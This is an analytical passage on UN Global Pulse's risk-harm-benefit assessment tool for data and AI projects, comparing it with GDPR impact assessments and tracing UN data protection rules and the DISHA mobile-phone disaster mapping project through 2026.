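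The sum also ignores severity. For most of the 200,000, help might mean clean water a day sooner, while for the villagers exposure could mean arrest or death. Multiplying by the severity scores hardly changes the result. Even if the team gives the help the lowest score, 1, and the harm the highest, 7, the totals are 120,000 for the help and 1,050 for the harm. The scores are useful for ranking harms but not as weights, because they would make a death only seven times as bad as the mildest harm.

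The percentages are also guesses. If relief workers would have found 150,000 of the displaced people anyway, the project can help only the other 50,000, and the expected number helped falls to 30,000. If the chance of exposure is 20% instead of 3%, the expected number harmed rises to 1,000. With both changes, the ratio falls from 800 to 30, though the project itself is the same. *Data Protection Impact Assessments (DPIAs)*, a chapter in a handbook for humanitarian organisations, warns that a risk is not necessarily unlikely because no incidents have been recorded, and recommends treating a potentially severe risk of unknown likelihood as high. Under that rule and the similar one in Level 2, a team that had made up the 3% would have to enter "high".

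The column for data non-use could make the comparison even more lopsided, because a team could count the same people twice. The 200,000 people who might get help if the agency uses the records are the same people who might go without if it does not, so a team could enter them both as a benefit of use and as a risk of non-use.

The estimates are more useful for comparing versions of the project. Suppose that using district totals instead of individual phone records would lower the chance of success to 55% and the chance of exposure to 0.5%. The expected numbers would then be 110,000 people helped and 25 harmed. These are still guesses, but the team can see that district totals would remove five-sixths of the expected harm and about a twelfth of the expected benefit, so it should probably choose them.

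### Weak points and the case for a minimum

The main weakness is that the project's own team fills in the form and supplies every important number. The team's members may all work for the same institution. Global Pulse recommends at least four reviewers, but the signature page lets one person act as both legal and privacy expert, which can leave only three, including the project leader.

The form has no rule for settling a disagreement among them. If the project leader and the security expert vote to proceed and the privacy expert votes to stop, the form only records the three opinions. In practice the decision would probably go to whoever has the most authority, who may be the project leader. The Centre for Humanitarian Data's *Data Impact Assessments* (2020), a UN guidance note on which Global Pulse collaborated, advises organisations to decide before an assessment what they will do for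 each possible outcome. A team could do the same for a split vote, for instance by agreeing to refer the project to a senior official outside it if anyone votes No.

The tool's treatment of transparency looks like an editing mistake. A team that will tell nobody about its use of the data answers No to question 3.1, and this triggers no risk signal. The tool should require an explanation, because secrecy is only sometimes justified. Part 5 provides a partial safeguard by asking the team to consider the risks arising from every earlier No. However, that instruction refers to questions 6.1 and 6.2, which do not exist. Global Pulse probably renumbered the questions without updating all the references.

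The Centre for Humanitarian Data describes the tool as designed for both data and artificial intelligence projects, yet neither level has a question specific to AI models. Both cover bias and data quality, and in Level 2 Global Pulse recommends that human experts take part in every analysis. These are relevant, but a team could complete both forms without recording how often a model is wrong, whether it fails more often for some groups, or how someone could challenge a decision based on its output. Those may be the most important questions for a system that decides which households receive aid.

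Global Pulse defends the tool by saying it offers "only minimum guidance". It describes both levels as general examples for internal self-regulation, says they are not legal documents, and encourages users to add questions for their own projects, risks and circumstances. There is a good argument for keeping the guidance minimal, since the tool is meant for organisations with different legal powers and very different projects. A small field office is also more likely to finish a short checklist than one that covers every technology, and an agency can add questions about AI without waiting for Global Pulse.

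This addresses the complaint about missing questions better than the complaint about who answers them, because the team that might overlook a danger must also notice that the form needs extending. A rule for split votes and a stronger requirement for an outside reviewer would add only a few lines.

### Compared with a standard impact assessment

The usual alternative is a data protection impact assessment (DPIA). The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), known as the GDPR, requires an organisation to carry one out before processing personal data in a way that is likely to pose a high risk to people. The assessment must describe the processing, consider whether it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks and set out safeguards. The organisation must consult its data protection officer, if it has one, and seek the views of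 the people concerned where appropriate. If the risk would remain high, it must also consult the regulator, which normally has up to eight weeks to give written advice and can use its legal powers. Global Pulse's tool has no equivalent to this consultation with a regulator.

A DPIA also requires more detail about the data. In March 2026 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's regulators, adopted a draft *Template for Data Protection Impact Assessment* for public consultation. Under the draft, an organisation has to justify each item of personal data, who receives it and how long it will be kept. It also has to consider alternatives and give evidence that it has chosen the least intrusive effective option. In the flood example, that would mean explaining why district totals were not enough.

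Global Pulse's tool is better suited to group harm than a DPIA. The GDPR covers personal data, so a map of anonymous district totals may not need a DPIA, even if it endangers a village. Global Pulse's tool requires a team to consider people the data does not identify. The team also has to consider the consequences of not using the data. The European form has no separate section for this, although it does cover benefits to individuals and society.

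A UN agency could combine the two by adding the questions on group harm and non-use to a DPIA. The humanitarian handbook's version of a DPIA already includes a review or audit by a data protection expert. Under rules that the United Nations (2024) issued for the Secretariat, its Chief Data Protection and Privacy Officer also gives independent advice on compliance, including on data impact assessments. However, the officer is part of the UN and not an outside regulator.

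## Spread and use across the UN, 2016 to 2026

Global Pulse's ideas spread quickly into UN-wide documents. There is much less evidence that people used its assessment tool on real projects.

### The 2017 guidance note

Global Pulse drafted UNDG's *Big Data for Achievement of the 2030 Agenda* with contributions from its advisory group. The note covers data that companies collect in real time and share with UN development agencies. Under the note, an agency should carry out a risks, harms and benefits assessment before it starts using such data or substantially changes how it uses it. The assessment should cover the likelihood, magnitude and severity of each harm, as the later Level 2 form does. It should also cover groups that nobody has yet noticed in the data, and how well the people using the data and the people in it understand what data can reveal. Agencies should also avoid leaving decisions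 that affect people to algorithms alone.

None of this is binding. UNDG describes the note as "only a minimum basis for self-regulation" and encourages agencies to monitor their own compliance.

The note is less strict about consent than Global Pulse's 2016 draft principles. Like the 2019 checklist, it accepts an agency's own mandate as a ground for using personal data and includes the same last-resort test, so the conflict between these two provisions goes back to at least 2017. A mandate can also justify deliberately re-identifying people, so an agency could in theory identify the person behind a coded phone record if its mandate called for it.

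The note is stricter than the checklist on openness. Under the note, an agency should tell the public in plain language what data it is using, why, for how long and with what algorithms, unless it has a legitimate reason for secrecy. The checklist does not signal a risk when a team discloses none of this.

### The UN Privacy Policy Group and the 2018 principles

The UN Privacy Policy Group, which began in September 2016, had the wider task of developing a practical framework for data protection across the UN system, covering all personal data, not only data supplied by companies. Global Pulse co-chaired the group with the UN's Office of Information and Communications Technology and ran its secretariat. The group's membership list has 30 entries, including the refugee agency, the World Health Organization, the World Bank and several departments of the UN Secretariat.

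In April 2018 the High-Level Committee on Management, which sets common policies for UN organisations, decided to work with the group on a set of principles. The group's members endorsed the text unanimously. The committee adopted it on 11 October, according to UN CEB, the board of UN agency heads to which the committee belongs.

UN CEB's *Principles on Personal Data Protection and Privacy* has ten short principles on matters such as purpose, proportionality, security and transfers to third parties. UN organisations are "encouraged to adhere" to them and keep their legal immunities. These undemanding terms may help explain how 30 bodies agreed within six months. An organisation can process personal data with consent, in the person's best interests, under its mandate, or on "any other legal basis" that it specifically identifies, which lets each organisation write its own exception.

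The principles include only part of Global Pulse's approach. Under them, organisations should carry out "risk-benefit assessments or equivalent assessments" for as long as they process personal data, which is more demanding than a single assessment at the start. But the principles give no guidance on what an assessment should contain and don't mention the risks of not using data. Where appropriate, an organisation may also use them as a benchmark for non-personal data that could put groups at risk, but this is optional. The organisation would therefore decide how much protection to give a map of anonymous phone totals, for example.

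The principles did improve on Global Pulse's 2016 draft in one respect, by stating that organisations should, where possible, tell people how to ask to see, correct or delete their data, provided this does not defeat the purpose of using the data.

During the pandemic the group also wrote the United Nations' *Joint Statement on Data Protection and Privacy in the COVID-19 Response*. The UN organisations that endorsed it supported using data and technology against the virus in ways that protect privacy. The statement is based on the 2018 principles and recommendations in the Secretary-General's Data Strategy. Because the principles only encourage compliance, endorsing the statement probably added political pressure but no new legal duty.

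### One recorded use of the tool

Several organisations have recommended the assessment tool. CGIAR's guidelines explain when researchers should use it, and UNDG's note cites an early version. These recommendations show that people knew about the tool, but not that they completed an assessment with it.

In 2020 the Centre for Humanitarian Data, part of the UN's humanitarian coordination office, published a guidance note written with Global Pulse, the International Committee of the Red Cross and Privacy International, which had criticised Global Pulse's work some years earlier. A review of 55 guidance documents had found 22 different approaches to assessing data projects. The note gives three examples that aid organisations could adapt: Global Pulse's tool, the Red Cross's data protection impact assessment and a form that the Red Cross and Red Crescent use when reuniting families.

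The case is a Global Pulse project that used neural networks to map structures in refugee settlements from satellite images. Legal, policy, technical and programme staff did the assessment together. They found that the maps could reveal where vulnerable people lived, which in a conflict could lead to persecution or death. They also found that the algorithm could miss some groups, who might then go without aid.

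In response, the team planned to review how securely and for how long it stored the data, train staff on the algorithm, and limit which results it published. It also re-evaluated the risks as the technology and data sources changed. Limiting publication was probably the most important measure, because the main danger came from people outside the project seeing the maps.

This is good evidence that the tool can lead a team to change a project, but it is a short, favourable account of a Global Pulse project in a document that Global Pulse helped to write. The Centre does not give the team's estimates, explain whether refugees or their representatives took part, or confirm that the team carried out every measure. It is also hard to tell how much the tool contributed without seeing the form, because an experienced team might well have realised on its own that a map of refugees is dangerous.

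Apart from this case and the trials of 2015 and 2016, no named project is known to have completed the assessment, either in a Pulse Lab or at the refugee agency (UNHCR), UNICEF, the World Food Programme (WFP) or the International Organization for Migration (IOM). No team is known to have cancelled a project because of an assessment, and no completed form appears to be public.

The tool may have been used more than this suggests. Level 2 records are for authorised staff and auditors, and organisations rarely announce projects they have abandoned. On the other hand, agencies needed the tool less if they already had their own rules. UNDG's bibliography includes a UNHCR data protection policy from 2015, a WFP guide and an IOM manual. Global Pulse would also have had good reason to publicise any other successes. The Centre and its partners, including Global Pulse, recommended sharing the results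 of assessments as far as confidentiality allows. Publishing even a shortened version of the refugee mapping assessment would have been a good start.

### The expert group and the move towards AI

In November 2019 Global Pulse enlarged its advisory group and renamed it the Expert Group on Governance of Data and AI. LIRNEasia, whose chair, Rohan Samarajiva, remained a member, reported that the group would focus more on human rights and the ethics of AI, in line with the Secretary-General's strategy on new technologies. The enlarged group first met in Geneva from 13 to 15 November. The new focus had little visible effect on the assessment tool, since Level 2, released the following year, had no questions specific to AI models.

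According to UN Global Pulse (2024), it became the Secretary-General's Innovation Lab in 2022, after internal reviews, and added foresight and behavioural design to its methods. By 2025 its work ranged from tourism in Uganda to sea level rise in Indonesia. Three of its 23 projects that year belonged to DISHA (Data Insights for Social and Humanitarian Action), a partnership that supplies AI and data tools for disaster response.

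### DISHA and 50 million phones

In December 2024 Global Pulse signed an agreement with Globe Telecom, one of the largest phone companies in the Philippines. Globe provides data for free and, according to Globe (2025), was the first mobile operator to join DISHA. UN Global Pulse's *Scaling What Matters* (2026) describes daily updates of anonymised and aggregated data on more than 50 million subscribers, about half of the country's mobile users. The early Pulse Lab projects had mostly used a single release of records or studied one past event. Globe's feed is permanent, so aid agencies no longer have to negotiate for data during a disaster.

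The system looks for unusual changes in calls, messages, data use and connections to each mast. If a town's phone activity suddenly drops while a neighbouring town's rises, people have probably moved from one to the other. A second model uses census results and patterns of phone use to estimate which municipalities are poorest. Aid agencies can then compare the results of both models to look for already poor areas where many displaced people have arrived.

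From June 2025, Global Pulse used the system in at least six disasters, including floods, typhoons and the October earthquakes in Cebu and Davao Oriental. The UN's humanitarian coordination office, WFP, the UN Population Fund (UNFPA) and the charity Catholic Relief Services used the results. Global Pulse estimates that the disasters affected 5.6 million people. That figure measures need, not how many people got help sooner because of the phone data. A team completing Level 2 would have to estimate that much smaller number to judge the benefit.

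Global Pulse describes the privacy safeguards in general terms. It says the data are anonymised and aggregated, the agreement has "robust privacy and data protection safeguards", and users sign a standard agreement. Its account of the project does not give the smallest number of phones the system will report for an area. This minimum matters because a total for a village with only a few active phones could come close to describing one family.

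The maps have become more detailed, and a change like this is a good reason to repeat an assessment. At the users' request, Global Pulse began grouping data by phone mast, which shows movements within a municipality. Its earlier research with MIT had found that extra detail is not always worth the added risk. The aid agencies said they needed the detail, and they may be right, since a municipality can contain both flooded villages and safe ones. But a map of villages that have just emptied would also be useful to looters, even if it identified nobody.

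UN Global Pulse's *Unlocking data and AI solutions for social impact*, on DISHA's website, lists two standards that the programme follows: the UN's Principles for the Ethical Use of Artificial Intelligence, and guidance on data responsibility from the Inter-Agency Standing Committee, a forum of UN and other aid organisations. Global Pulse also promises to fully disclose the limitations of its products. It does not mention its assessment tool there, although it still offered the tool on its main website in mid-2026. The DISHA team may use the tool internally, but there is no public evidence either way.

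DISHA's other two products work from satellite images. One helps analysts at UNOSAT, the UN's satellite centre, find damaged buildings. With suitable images, it can produce first results in one or two days, compared with up to two weeks by hand. After Hurricane Melissa in 2025, it was about 80% accurate. UNOSAT published those results, and its analysts remain responsible for checking the model's work, which fits UNDG's advice against leaving decisions to algorithms.

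The other product maps refugee shelters, with a target of 60 settlements by mid-2026. It closely resembles the project in the Centre for Humanitarian Data's note. The Centre advises teams to check whether anyone has already assessed a similar activity. Global Pulse could therefore start from its own earlier assessment and examine what a newer model and more settlements have changed.

### The Secretariat's current rules

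In March 2024 the Secretary-General issued a bulletin on data protection, a binding internal order that puts the 2018 principles into effect for all the UN Secretariat's activities (United Nations, 2024). The head of each office must carry out a data impact assessment in any of seven situations. These include processing large amounts of personal data, combining several datasets in a significant way, and using AI to process data that the bulletin covers.

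Another of the seven is processing "non-personal data in a sensitive context", meaning data that identify nobody but could still put individuals or groups at risk. Considering group harm was optional under the 2018 principles, but the bulletin makes it a reason for a compulsory assessment. DISHA's phone data probably qualify, because they show where displaced people are during a disaster. Global Pulse is part of the Secretary-General's office and signed the agreement with Globe nine months after the bulletin took effect, so it probably had to assess the project, though not necessarily with its own tool. No assessment appears to be public, and the bulletin does not require publication. The Secretariat's Chief Data Protection and Privacy Officer keeps records of assessments and may have a copy.

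The assessment is meant to identify "potential risks, harms and benefits", the same three terms used in the name of Global Pulse's tool. The bulletin does not mention the tool, but its Levels 1 and 2 together would cover most of what the assessment must contain.

Global Pulse's tool treats not using data as a risk of its own, whereas the bulletin lists not processing data as one way to prevent harm. An office following the bulletin could still count the lives that data might save as a benefit, but it does not have to consider separately what would happen without the data. This makes it harder for a team to count the same people twice, though the team might also overlook the harm that doing nothing could cause.

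The bulletin shares some of the tool's weakness, because the head of the office that wants the data also decides whether to use them. The head can choose whether to consult the Chief Data Protection and Privacy Officer during an assessment. However, the officer can review any use of data without being asked, and the UN's internal auditors can check whether offices comply.

People outside the UN can also ask the Secretariat to show them their personal data, correct or delete them, or stop using them. If an office refuses, a committee of UN staff can in most cases review the decision and make a recommendation to a senior official, who makes the final decision. This gives people more recourse than a phone user in Senegal or Uganda had in 2016, but it is of little use against group harm because requests must concern the person's own data. A Filipino villager, for example, could not use this procedure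 to object to a map that shows only how many people left the village.

The bulletin binds only the Secretariat, which includes the humanitarian coordination office. WFP and UNFPA follow their own rules, and Catholic Relief Services is not part of the UN. Before sharing data outside the UN, a Secretariat office must make reasonable efforts to ensure that the recipient protects the data equally well.

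The Secretariat has also advised its staff on everyday AI tools. In the *Updated UN Guidance on the Use of AI Tools at Work* (2025), the UN's chief technology officer made Microsoft's Copilot Chat the only free chatbot that staff could use for work. Staff may enter confidential information but not strictly confidential information, and they remain responsible for checking the chatbot's answers. The guidance does not list an impact assessment among the steps for staff, but the bulletin requires one whenever an office uses AI to process personal data, with no exception for routine tasks. If an aid worker asked Copilot to summarise interviews with named refugees, the office would seem to need an assessment that covers this use. Assessing every conversation would be impractical, but an office could assess the chatbot once and set rules for the kinds of data that staff may enter.
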